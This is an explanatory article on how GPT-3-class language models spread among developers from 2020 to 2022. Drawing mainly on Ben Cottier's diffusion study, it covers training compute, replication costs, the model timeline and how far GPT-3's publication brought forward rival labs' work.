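# How the spread of GPT-3-class language models could affect when transformative AI arrives and who leads its development

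## What does it mean for a model like GPT-3 to spread, and what could that change?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and offered access to it as a service, but did not release the model itself. Over the next two years, other developers acquired models of similar ability, and some let outsiders download them. AI governance researchers call this spread diffusion. They study it mainly because it might affect the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning a future AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If leading models spread easily between developers, TAI could come sooner, and it could come from a different developer or from several at nearly the same time.

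Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of TAI refers only to AI's consequences. It doesn't include a test that a model could pass, so no benchmark score can settle how far away TAI is.

### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 consists mostly of 175 billion numbers, called weights or parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that this was ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type had. The weights are set by training, in which the program predicts the next fragment of a real text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to predict better. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without asking its developer. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model is harder, because the best machine-learning chip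 on sale in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would have taken at least five chips.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For each token, or fragment of training text, the forward pass through the network requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which corrects the weights, requires twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14E+23 FLOP. This was expensive even for OpenAI. After discovering that a software bug had left some benchmark questions in the training text, the team reported the problem but did not retrain the model because they could not afford to.

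GPT-3 can take on a new task from a few examples typed in by the user, with no further training. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4%, up from a previous best of 68.0%. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, while a much smaller model trained specially for such questions scored 36.6%.

OpenAI had some reason to expect a gain before it paid for the run. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a wide range of smaller models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model predicts text better. When a developer divides its compute well between model size and data, the loss L follows a simple curve in the training compute C:

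L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C₀ is a constant.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Progress by this method is therefore expensive, but it is predictable. A developer can train small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a far larger model before buying the chips. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the depth and width of the network hardly mattered within broad limits, so an imitator need not get every detail of the design right.

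In 2020, some researchers doubted that the scaling trend would continue. Doubling model size had recently improved results on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5%, and one group concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 then extended the trend across two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. That result was useful to other developers even without the model itself, but it needs careful interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can differ between regimes. Developers also can't infer from a forecast of the loss which tasks a model will be able to do.

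People outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 only through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in text and sends back the model's continuation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service opened in June 2020 as a free two-month private trial. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing its models, the first being that it needed the income. Microsoft became an exception in September 2020, when OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to it for its own products and services (OpenAI, 2020).

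### What spreads, and by which routes

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study that Ben Cottier finished in late 2022 during a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He calls any product of AI research an artifact, such as a trained model, a dataset, a piece of code or an algorithmic insight. Diffusion happens when a developer acquires an artifact that another developer already has, or an equivalent of it. A company that trains its own equivalent of GPT-3 meets this definition, but one that only subscribes to GPT-3 does not. Diffusion in this sense also excludes the adoption of AI by ordinary users.

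Cottier defines a "GPT-3-like" model as a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every prediction) trained to predict text, with at least 1E+23 FLOP of compute and enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws. GPT-3 used about three times that much compute. The definition has no upper limit, so a much stronger dense model also qualifies. The looser term "GPT-3-class model" means a language model comparable to GPT-3 in design and ability.

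A FLOP threshold is a crude measure of a model's ability, as Cottier admits, because a developer can waste any amount of compute. He preferred it because developers have a strong incentive not to waste compute, and because outsiders can usually estimate how much was used from a few published facts. Test scores are harder to compare, particularly between a model trained mostly on English and one trained mostly on Chinese. The requirement that the network be dense is harder to justify, because it excludes models that use only part of their weights at a time, and some of those may matter for the same reasons dense models do.

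The simplest route of diffusion is open publication, in which the developer makes the artifact available to others. In replication, another developer trains a new model from scratch on the same design to try to match the original. Cottier counts an attempt as successful if the two models' scores differ by no more than two percentage points on the benchmarks they share, a margin he calls somewhat arbitrary. Replication can also use the original model's outputs instead of its training data. This variant, a form of distillation, requires only access to the service, so it is possible even when the developer withholds the weights.

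Incremental research, where a team changes an existing method a little and produces something as good or better, is much more common in AI. Cottier includes it, although it isn't strictly copying, because a team that can improve on a model could probably have replicated it, and because so few organisations can afford plain replication that the sample would otherwise be tiny.

The remaining routes bypass the developer's consent. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists theft and leaks of information. A thief takes the weights from private servers and may keep them secret, while a leaker has legitimate access and makes them public. Cottier's taxonomy also includes extortion. He was 80% confident that the lawful routes were the most common and important in his cases, but the available evidence favors that conclusion because researchers publish papers about their models, while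 thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

Tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying, fits this scheme badly. Cottier concentrates on artifacts and sets it aside, but researchers take it with them when they change employers. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, employs people who built GPT-3, so a comparable model from Anthropic is hardly a replication in the sense that one from a lab without those people would be.

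Independent discovery can look like diffusion from outside, but the two are different. Suppose one company announces a model in May and a second announces a similar one in December. The second company may have followed the first company's paper, or it may have been working from the same earlier literature. If it would have finished in December anyway, the paper made no difference. Any claim about the effect of publishing GPT-3 therefore depends on a guess about when others would have built a similar model without that publication.

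### Why some inputs travel better than others

Cottier lists four inputs a developer needs to build a model: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute is the hardest of these to spread, because a developer who learns how to train GPT-3 from a paper still has to buy or rent chips, or find a sponsor, if they have none.

Training data is easier to obtain. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, and added books, Wikipedia and other collections. Anyone could start from the same archive, but they would have to repeat the filtering, using the method Brown and colleagues published.

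Insights take the fewest resources to copy. Some are better procedures. Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that the Transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, had surpassed an older method on one translation benchmark with 61 times less training compute. Other insights concern how to use existing procedures. For example, a developer who reads and believes the scaling laws knows what to invest in.

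Talent lies somewhere in between. The GPT-3 paper's contributions list credits one engineer with fast low-level code for the chips and another with the memory savings that let the model train at reduced numerical precision. Readers learn that this work was necessary, but the paper doesn't equip them to do it. This engineering practice and the insights together make up the know-how for training a model. The know-how and the model are separate, and either can spread without the other.

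### Four effects that can come apart

Rethink Priorities identifies four effects of diffusion as the most important. Diffusion can change when transformative AI (TAI) arrives, who leads AI development, how large their lead is, and how many developers are close enough to be contenders. The last three can in turn affect when TAI arrives and how hard developers compete.

Faster spread does not always mean both an earlier date for transformative AI (TAI) and a closer contest to build it, though people often discuss the two effects as one. An invented example shows why they should be kept separate. Three developers, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, are working towards TAI at the same constant pace. Alpha has 60 months of work left, Beta has 72 and Gamma has 120. A contender is any developer who will finish no more than 12 months after the first.

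| What spreads | Months left (Alpha / Beta / Gamma) | TAI arrives in | Leader | Lead over the next | Contenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 / 72 / 120 | 60 months | Alpha | 12 months | 2 |
| An outside group publishes an idea that saves everyone 12 months of work still ahead of them all | 48 / 60 / 108 | 48 months | Alpha | 12 months | 2 |
| Beta learns how Alpha solved a problem that Beta still faces | 60 / 64 / 120 | 60 months | Alpha | 4 months | 2 |
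| Gamma obtains an old model of Alpha's, no better than what Beta has | 60 / 72 / 72 | 60 months | Alpha | 12 months | 3 |
| Beta improves on a result of Alpha's and gets past it | 60 / 55 / 120 | 55 months | Beta | 5 months | 2 |

The shared idea brings TAI forward by a year without changing the lead. What Beta learns from Alpha cuts the lead by two thirds but does not affect when TAI arrives. So evidence that followers are catching up is not by itself evidence that TAI will come sooner, and a policy that protects the lead may not give anyone more time before TAI arrives.

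The example leaves out how the companies react, which is much of the difficulty. Alpha might spend more when it sees Beta closing in, or spend less because rivals will copy whatever it pays for. Beta might deliberately stay just behind and let Alpha bear the cost of exploring. Cottier calls this drafting, as when a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. He calls it leapfrogging when Beta overtakes Alpha, as in the last row. A company that only wants to use AI also has less reason to build its own model if it has access to someone else's, which runs counter to the usual assumption that spread increases competition.

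### What GPT-3 can tell us about TAI

Cottier's evidence is a set of case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven meet his definition. He included the other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, because they seem to have come from failed attempts to build a model that would meet it. The project took about 500 hours, with most of the research done between April and August 2022. He consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models and 13 on AI governance. He could not get the relevant facts from the developers of most of the nine models, so many of his figures are estimates, some with ranges that span a factor of ten.

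He gives three reasons to think that such cases are relevant to TAI. First, models may keep spreading in broadly the same ways until TAI arrives, especially if that happens within ten years or so. Second, TAI may resemble a language model, which is more likely if essentially the same methods can produce it with more compute and data. Third, even if a great deal changes, history gives forecasters a starting point.

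The third reason is safe but weak, since it would justify studying almost any technology. The case depends mostly on the first, and Cottier himself raises the main doubt about it. Extrapolating the trends of the time, he projected that the investment behind a leading system would reach around $1 trillion in 2032, which would shut out nearly every imitator and give the owner strong motives for secrecy. He also warns that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, that a counterexample could overturn some of his conclusions, and that many of them rest on argument and intuition more than on hard data. I am no more confident than he is, because nine models can show that a route of diffusion exists but not how often developers will take it.

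GPT-3-class ability is now far below the state of the art. A developer that obtained GPT-3's weights in 2026 would barely be closer to transformative AI, so the models of 2020 to 2022 matter today as a precedent for how capabilities spread. Their relevance depends on whether the know-how behind the strongest current models reaches other developers by the same routes, how long that takes, and whether those developers have the compute to use it.

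## How did other developers come to have models like GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022?

Most other developers trained their own. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, and Cottier found no theft or leak of a comparable model in these years, so anyone who wanted the weights of a GPT-3-class model before May 2022 had to build one. Companies built nine such models in that time. None was an exact copy of GPT-3, and outsiders could not easily get the weights of any of them. In May 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, began sharing a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with researchers.

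### The models in order

DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, was the first other developer to build a model like GPT-3. Its work on larger language models began soon after the researcher Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". DeepMind trained its model, Gopher, for 920 hours in November and December 2020, using nearly twice GPT-3's training compute. It didn't publish the results until December 2021, so for a year outsiders had no way of knowing that another lab had passed OpenAI. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the previous best results on 100 tasks, or 81% of those tested.

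The table gives Cottier's estimates of when each later model finished training and his judgement of its ability. He based many of those judgements on training compute because the developers used different benchmarks and languages.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | about October 2020 | 2021 | 207 | worse |
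| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 | better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | about May 2021 | May 2021 | 204 | plausibly equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | about June 2021 | August 2021 | 178 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | about July 2021 | October 2021 | 530 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | about July 2021 | October 2021 | 245 | probably equal |
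| LaMDA-PT | Google, US | by September 2021 | September 2021 | 137 | probably worse |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | about September 2021 | December 2021 | 260 | probably equal |
| PaLM | Google, US | about November 2021 | April 2022 | 540 | better |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, UK | by March 2022 | March 2022 | 70 | better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, volunteers | January 2022 | February 2022 | 20 | worse |
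| OPT-175B | Meta, US | January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 | similar (later doubted) |
| BLOOM | BigScience, international | July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 | similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | by August 2022 | August 2022 | 130 | probably better |

PanGu-α shows why parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model is comparable to GPT-3. Huawei, the company Recurrent AI, Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory gave it more parameters than GPT-3 but trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Training used 5.0E+22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and half of what Cottier's definition requires. Cottier could not establish whether the team ran out of time or money, or hit a technical fault it couldn't fix.

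The later Chinese models did not have this problem. Inspur reported using slightly more compute to train Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on computers that Peng Cheng Laboratory provided. So at least two Chinese companies had models of roughly GPT-3's class by the autumn of 2021, well before anyone could request the weights of a Western one. The state supported organisations that already had the skills, and Cottier found no GPT-3-class model built by a government lab alone.

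All nine models before Meta's came from incremental research. PaLM was much bigger than GPT-3, Yuan 1.0 worked in Chinese, Jurassic-1-Jumbo split text into different fragments, and Chinchilla balanced model size and training data differently. Cottier thinks this is because a company that can afford such a training run would rather build a better model, or at least one new enough to publish, than copy GPT-3.

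Cottier knew of only two projects that clearly aimed to match GPT-3. One was run by EleutherAI, a collective that formed in July 2020 to make a public version of the model. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account, the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and then GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 9.3E+22 FLOP, just under Cottier's threshold and less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

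The other project was Meta's OPT-175B. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match the sizes and roughly the performance of the GPT-3 models, and took most of their design settings from OpenAI's paper. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access to the full model.

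Two more models followed within three months. BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration started by the American company Hugging Face. Two French state agencies supplied computing time worth about €3 million, and the team published the model's weights. Tsinghua's GLM-130B ran on chips that the Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI paid for. Its developers reported beating GPT-3 by one percentage point on a broad exam-style benchmark, by four on LAMBADA and by nine on a collection of reasoning tasks. Cottier suspected that they had picked favourable tests, but still thought GLM-130B was better than GPT-3.

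### How long did it take?

Other developers took between seven months and more than two years to follow GPT-3, depending on which event one counts. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It published Gopher 19 months after GPT-3, by which time other companies had announced models of their own, beginning with Naver after 12 months. Researchers could apply for the weights of OPT-175B after about 23 months, and BLOOM appeared after about 26. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

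The gap also depends on the starting point. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. If so, DeepMind finished its model about 14 months after OpenAI did, and the seven-month figure, which counts from publication, understates how far DeepMind was behind. That figure is still the right one for estimating how quickly a rival can respond to a publication. The 23 or 26 months are more relevant to concerns about who can run a model without its developer's permission.

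Even those depend on treating OPT-175B as GPT-3's equal. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 standard language tasks. With no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and some of the other results were hard to interpret because the test sets were small. When the prompt included examples, OPT-175B's average score fell below GPT-3's. This is a significant weakness because GPT-3 was notable for learning from such examples. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again, he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. Without it, the first open equivalent is BLOOM at the earliest, or a later model if BLOOM also fell short.

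*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 held by researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere. Participants suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. This was a good forecast for the best-resourced rival, DeepMind, which began training Gopher in November 2020 and finished inside that window, counting from GPT-3's publication. But a comparable model took two and a half to four times as long as forecast to enter general circulation. The participants had urged the leading developers to use their head start to set norms for the field. Developers outside the richest labs took much longer to catch up than the participants had feared, which left more time for that work.

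### What did a copy cost?

OPT-175B has nearly the same number of parameters as GPT-3, so it is the best case for comparing costs. The dollar figures below are Cottier's estimates, with his 90% intervals where he gives them.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12M ($5M–33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials | $49M | $6M |
| Core team | 25 (give or take half) | 11 (give or take half) |
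| Nvidia chip | V100 | A100 |
| Chip's peak speed | 125 teraflop/s | 312 teraflop/s |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 21% | 47% |

Cottier assumed that a developer uses three times as much compute for the whole project as for the final training run, with an interval of two to five times, because it also has to run experiments and recover from failures. The estimated totals are somewhat more than three times the final run, probably because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards, which raises the average.

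The final training run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because each chip did more computation per second. GPT-3's chips each achieved about 26 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second), or 21% of their peak of 125, while Zhang and colleagues reported up to 147 teraflop/s per chip, about 5.6 times as much. A factor of 2.5 came from the faster chip and 2.2 from using it better, due partly to the engineers and partly to the chip's larger memory. Google's cloud service charged similar prices for both chips, so the extra speed reduced the cost almost proportionally. The remaining factor of about 1.25 is too small to explain with any confidence, because the two cost intervals together allow for a fall of anywhere from 2 to 22 times.

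This comparison assumes that both developers did the same amount of training. The amounts were probably about equal, though Meta's OPT-175B saw less varied text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Meta's corpus held only about 180 billion, but the team planned its learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over 300 billion tokens, which implies going through much of the corpus twice. The hardware figures are consistent with that plan. Cottier's data give 33 days of training, and 992 chips running at 147 teraflop/s for 33 days perform about 4.2E+23 operations. That is enough for nearly 400 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion would leave a quarter of the time for stoppages.

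By then there was also a cheaper way to reach the same result. In March 2022 DeepMind published a revised scaling law along with Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss L from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the term for model size comes to 0.06 and the term for data to 0.25, so the model was limited far more by too little text than by too few parameters. Cottier calculated that the way to reach the same total loss, about 2.00, with the least compute is to train a model of 15 billion parameters on 1.17 trillion tokens. This takes 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. He estimated that it would cost $0.3 million on a developer's own chips and about $1 million on rented ones. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal scores on particular tasks, and the developer has to collect four times as much text. Even so, by the end of 2022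 a small company could afford a project that had required a large one in 2020.

### What held others back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle. He estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a GPT-3-class model, with a 90% interval of 64% to 98%. Collecting the data cost at most a tenth as much as the final training run. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class had come from an AI company with more than $10 million, working alone or with academics or a state body.

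He ranks expertise second, but salaries understate its importance, because a team may be unable to hire the right people at any ordinary price. Zhang and colleagues described what such people spend their time on. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged several times, shooting up instead of falling. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and continue. They also switched to a different training algorithm midway, but progress stalled and they switched back.

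Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier expresses the total compute budget B as

B = K × Q × C × D / U

where Q is the number of operations in the final run, C the list price per operation on rented chips at full speed, D the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, U the share of the chips' speed that it achieves, and K the ratio of all compute to the final run. For GPT-3's compute on A100 chips, Q × C is about $0.8 million. A top lab that owns its chips (D = 0.3), gets half their speed (U = 0.5) and wastes little on trials (K = 2) would spend about $1 million. A small team with a rental discount (D = 0.63), less efficient code (U = 0.3) and more false starts (K = 5) would spend about $8.6 million. Skill accounts for a factor of roughly four in that gap, and the rest comes from owning the hardware.

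After allowing for error, Cottier estimated $2 million for a leading lab and $10 million for four people with two years of relevant experience between them. He was 70% confident that this was broadly right. He also acknowledged that the share of chip speed a team achieves does not rise linearly with its experience.

EleutherAI is a test of this ranking because it had some skill and very little money. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, first told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3 with more chips, but later estimated a 40–50% chance that it had the necessary talent. Cottier thought even that was too high because the team had never faced the problems that appear at full scale. However, one participant has since said that EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, the case is weaker evidence that a lack of compute stopped a group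 that was willing and able to copy GPT-3, although EleutherAI plainly could not have paid for a full-size run itself.

### What helped them

Cottier lists publicity first among the factors that made these projects easier or more likely. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper so as not to attract attention, and it attracted little for about six weeks. Then in mid-July 2020, people with trial access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, especially of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Google searches for the model rose from 1–2% of their peak to the peak in about two weeks, and relative search interest was highest in China. This doesn't prove that any company changed its plans, but Google's record suggests that interest could matter more than resources. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the means to build a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that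 she did not know whether it would have been a priority. Compute cannot have been the main obstacle for a company that rich. The next section takes up the harder question of how many months GPT-3 saved such companies.

Sponsored compute mattered most to developers who could not pay for their own. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips and in return learned what customers would need to train large models. French agencies provided the compute for BLOOM, and Zhipu.AI provided it for GLM-130B. All of these models arrived well after Gopher, so sponsorship let more developers have models like GPT-3 but did not help any of them catch up with the leading developers.

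Publicly available software helped developers with large and small budgets. Engineers have to divide the training of a network of GPT-3's size among many chips. They can split the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips, put different layers on different chips, and give separate groups of chips different batches of text. Combining these methods without leaving chips idle is difficult. Nvidia published code for this, called Megatron-LM, in September 2019, and a paper explaining how to scale the method to thousands of chips in April 2021. Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and EleutherAI all used the code. Black found the code frustrating to work with, but fast.

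Cottier calls the combined effect of such releases a diffusion cascade. It begins with a closed model that only one developer fully knows how to build. Other developers then publish pieces of the missing knowledge, often for reasons unrelated to that model, and each piece leaves the next team less to work out for itself. Eventually a team can work out the rest, and if it publishes too, the process continues with more knowledge already public.

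Meta, for example, built OPT-175B largely from other developers' published work. The architecture came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and the method of splitting text into tokens came from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. OpenAI had not released the software it trained GPT-3 with, so Meta used code from Nvidia. Much of the text came from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled and published for its own models. Meta's engineers still had to find out for themselves that parts of the Pile made training unstable. They then released their code, the smaller OPT models and a logbook of what had gone wrong, so that the next team could start with those lessons.

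Cottier rates software tools as the most important material feeding a cascade, followed by details that accumulate across many papers, then smaller models and datasets. No single item seems to have been decisive. He estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished its model about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. Meta would have gained less because its more experienced team could write the missing code itself. So holding back one component slows amateurs more than it slows a developer's closest rivals.

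### Does withholding an expensive model slow its spread?

The GPT-3 record suggests that it does, at least for people outside large companies. Two other models are a useful comparison because OpenAI also withheld their weights, but they cost much less to train.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but initially withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released a copy, using chips that Google lent them for free. One of them later said that a high-school student could have done it with Nvidia's code and enough money. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, without releasing its weights. Less than five months later, a group backed by the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable program that anyone could download and that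 cost well under $1 million to train.

Withholding the weights alone delayed other developers by about half a year or less. The delay was around four times as long for GPT-3, and the obvious difference is that a copy would have cost millions of dollars in 2020. The comparison supports Cottier's view that the cost of training explains most of the delay, but it can't settle the question because the three cases differ in many ways. The group behind Stable Diffusion had published its basic method in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 was announced, so Stable Diffusion was partly an independent invention and the short interval overstates how fast others copied DALL-E 2. GPT-2's imitators lost some of their reason to continue when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

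Matching GPT-3's abilities also became many times cheaper within two years, because chips improved and developers found a better balance between model size and training data. A developer that withholds an expensive model's weights, as OpenAI did throughout this period, can therefore expect to delay others only until they can afford to train a similar model. A rival as rich as DeepMind could afford to do so from the start.

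## How much sooner did others build large models because GPT-3 was published?

Cottier's best guess is that DeepMind and Google, which could easily afford large models, built them six months sooner because GPT-3 was published. His 90% interval is one to 18 months, so the effect could have been negligible or very large.

We can't directly observe how much time GPT-3's publication saved other developers, because we don't know when they would have built large models without it. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Without the paper, it would have finished in January 2021 if the paper saved it one month, or in June 2022 if the paper saved it 18 months. Both possibilities are compatible with the seven months DeepMind took.

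The only effect of publishing GPT-3 counted here is the time it saved others in building large models. A later section covers how a saving of a few months would affect when transformative AI arrives.

### How far ahead of expectations was GPT-3?

Cottier started by combining three estimates of when an observer in early 2020 would have expected a model as large as GPT-3. If GPT-3 came well ahead of the trend, rivals were probably not about to build a model that large, so the GPT-3 paper could have changed their plans more.

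The average-trend estimate comes from a public plot of the training compute of AI systems up to just before GPT-3, with the trend lines extended by eye until they reached GPT-3's 3E+23 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on which systems the trend includes.

| Systems in the trend line | Growth per year | Line reaches GPT-3's compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 6.3 times | 17 months after GPT-3 | 40% |
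| Language models, recent years only | 12.6 times | 9 months after | 20% |
| All systems, whole deep-learning era | not stated | 33 months after | 20% |
| Unusually large systems only | 2 times | 22 months after | 10% |
| All systems, recent years only | 2.5 times | 75 months after | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months. The 75-month result accounts for 7.5 of those months, and without it the average would be 19. Cottier called the data behind that result very noisy and excluded the result from his margin of error, but kept it in the average. He acknowledges a bigger problem, which is that an average line predicts a typical system, and GPT-3 was among the most expensive of its time. He therefore gave the 25-month estimate a weight of only 30%.

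Cottier tried to correct for that in his upper-range estimate. Systems that used about ten times as much compute as the trend line were common. For example, Google's language model Meena used 1.1E+23 FLOP in January 2020, when the trend for language models was at about 1E+22. So Cottier calculated when that trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He gave this estimate a weight of 50%.

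The two-month estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of ten as the allowance. At a growth rate of 6.3 times a year, a factor of ten equals 15 months, which leaves two of the 17 months. A factor of three would have left nine or ten. Google's translation system GNMT was roughly 350 times above the trend line in 2016, and an allowance that large would make GPT-3 nearly two years late. Cottier reasonably excluded GNMT as too unusual, but the data give no particular reason to choose ten.

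The remaining 20% went to a remark by one researcher who had trained language models at an AI safety lab, and who thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier" but added that it was hard to know. Cottier entered this as 12 months. The remark is a guess about GPT-3's effect, so it is a little circular to use it to estimate how unexpected GPT-3 was, and then to use that estimate to work out the effect.

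The sum is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months,

which Cottier rounds to 11, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. That interval is too narrow. He allowed each estimate an error of 10 months either way, which is one standard deviation of the trend results, and one standard deviation normally covers about two thirds of cases, not 90%. He also combined the errors as if they were independent, so that they partly cancel. The average-trend and upper-range estimates both use the same language line. If all the errors moved together, the same inputs would give an interval of about 1 to 21 months. Cottier says himself that the interval should probably be wider.

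Later data support a smaller figure. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a much larger set of models, running to May 2024, and found that the compute used to train language models had grown unusually fast until around mid-2020, when the largest of them caught up with the biggest AI systems of any kind. Before GPT-3, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year among notable systems and 6.9 a year among the ten largest. GPT-3 used 2.9 times as much compute as Google's Meena. At those rates, a developer that had just trained Meena would have reached GPT-3's scale between August and December 2020, about three to seven months after the GPT-3 paper. This is still an extrapolation, and it assumes that Google wanted to spend the compute on a model like GPT-3.

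### What did it change at DeepMind and Google?

Cottier used his judgement to lower the figure from 11 months of surprise to six months of effect, for two reasons. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3's size and results were impressive engineering but not surprising to researchers. The compute trends also don't account for the top labs' growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published a model called BERT. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning in 2020.

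According to Geoffrey Irving, the people who built Gopher already wanted to scale up language models for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This limits how much of Gopher could be due to GPT-3. Irving left open whether the organisational push from GPT-3 came from what DeepMind staff had heard before publication, the paper itself, or the publicity that summer, and Cottier couldn't separate these either. If the push came from word of mouth, OpenAI would not have slowed DeepMind much by withholding the paper.

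Later accounts agree that DeepMind lacked the will to build GPT-3 more than the means. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, assumes that the lab had the ability and resources. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) supports the point about resources, reporting that two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, published in 2017, each used more than 1E+23 FLOP. The essay attributes DeepMind's failure to build GPT-3 to its culture. The lab was used to working on problems with a clear goal, such as winning at Go, and to publishing in elite journals. GPT-3 had no such goal, many academics would have dismissed it as mere engineering, and in 2019 it was far from clear that the expense would pay off.

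Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises a similar account by Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had doubted that language models could lead to general intelligence, because they learn from text without any contact with the world it describes, but GPT-3's performance forced him to reconsider. Mallaby also says that DeepMind had no team ready to exploit the new methods, which is hard to reconcile with Irving's account. Perhaps a small group had started work while the leadership remained unconvinced, in which case the organisational push may just have been the leadership changing its mind.

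These accounts make it fairly credible that GPT-3's publication led others to build large models sooner, but they give little indication of how much sooner. Neither the essay nor Mallaby's account gives a number of months, and both were written after ChatGPT, when people were trying to explain OpenAI's success. The six-month estimate still depends on Cottier's judgement of a few trend lines and comments from three people, and there is about as much evidence for three months or twelve.

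Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws, it would have been six months before another developer made the same discovery, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He took this number directly from his estimate for DeepMind and Google, so the match isn't further evidence for either.

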